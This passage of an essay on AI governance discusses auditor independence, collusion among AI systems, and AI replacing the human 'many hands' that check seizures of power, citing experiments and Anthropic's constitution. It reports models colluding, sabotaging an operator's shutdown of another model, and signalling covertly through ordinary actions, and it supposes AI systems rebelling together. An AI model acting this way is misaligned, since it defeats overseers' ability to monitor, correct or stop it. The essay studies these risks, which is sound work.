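This works best if the systems fail independently. Suppose three AI auditors each have a 10 per cent chance of being untrustworthy. If their faults are unrelated, the chance that all three are untrustworthy is 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000. If they are copies of one model, the chance stays at 1 in 10. Systems that different companies train on much the same data would probably fall in between.

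Even independent systems might collude. Suppose three AI systems each receive 10 units of some resource under the rules, and people receive 70. If one system tried to take more on its own, the other two would oppose it. But if all three rebelled together and split everything, each would have about 33. Byrnes warns that rules would have to withstand such broad coalitions as well as lone cheats, and that no human rules have ever done so.

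In the market experiment, half of the ungoverned pairs colluded severely. Rehm also cites research in which models sabotaged an operator's attempt to shut down another model when they had nothing material to lose by doing so. Auditors might be less likely to collude if they came from different makers, could not communicate freely and earned rewards for exposing each other. Someone would still have to maintain these arrangements, and the systems might learn to signal to each other through their ordinary actions, as the firms in the experiment could through the quantities they produced.

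### The need for many hands

People who seize power have always needed other people to fight, keep records and carry out orders, as Leopold II needed his soldiers. This need is a check on power that nobody had to design, and it weakens if AI can do the work.

An audience member at Hadfield's talk raised a similar worry. People run all of today's institutions and can refuse, protest or rebel when those institutions go badly wrong. If AI took over the work, institutions could drift from what people want, or a few people who controlled the AI could gain enormous power. Hadfield replied that AI can follow human institutions without serving as a judge or voter in them. She conceded that corporations, which also have legal rights without being people, have already gained too much influence over American politics.

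Anthropic addresses the problem in its 2026 constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its models to behave and which it uses in training. The constitution says that illegitimate seizures of power have traditionally needed the cooperation of many soldiers, officials and citizens, and that replacing them with AI could remove this check. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to think of itself as one of the many whose cooperation is needed, and to refuse to help with such seizures even if Anthropic asks. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining it by fair means, whether courts, elections or a free press can still restrain them, and whether they are acting openly.

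A constitution can limit a president only if enough people refuse to carry out illegal orders. If AI systems replaced soldiers and officials, that limit would depend on whether the systems refused such orders, so their disposition to refuse would be part of the institution.

AI systems could refuse more effectively than people can. At Józefów, the men who refused had comrades to take their places. If every copy of a model refuses, there may be no one to replace them. But if the model can be persuaded to comply, every copy may comply at once, whereas an army usually contains some people who will refuse when others obey.

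Rehm's experiments suggest how that might happen. When models voted on a law to exile a member of the fishing community, it passed 8 per cent of the time if a preview named the victim and 55 per cent of the time if the removal would happen only in a future crisis. Showing the voters the full program did not eliminate the difference. Adding one sentence to the instructions could raise approval of an agent's own removal from 2.5 to 91 per cent. Someone planning a coup could similarly split the work into harmless-looking tasks, much as Milgram's volunteers were most obedient when another person pressed the switches.

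An AI that refuses too readily is also dangerous, because it would be deciding for itself which governments deserve obedience. Anthropic tries to limit this danger by asking Claude to object openly and decline to take part, without deceiving its overseers, sabotaging their work or resisting correction. Anthropic can then retrain a model that refuses for bad reasons, but the company, or anyone who took control of it, could also train away justified refusals unless outsiders can find out and stop them.
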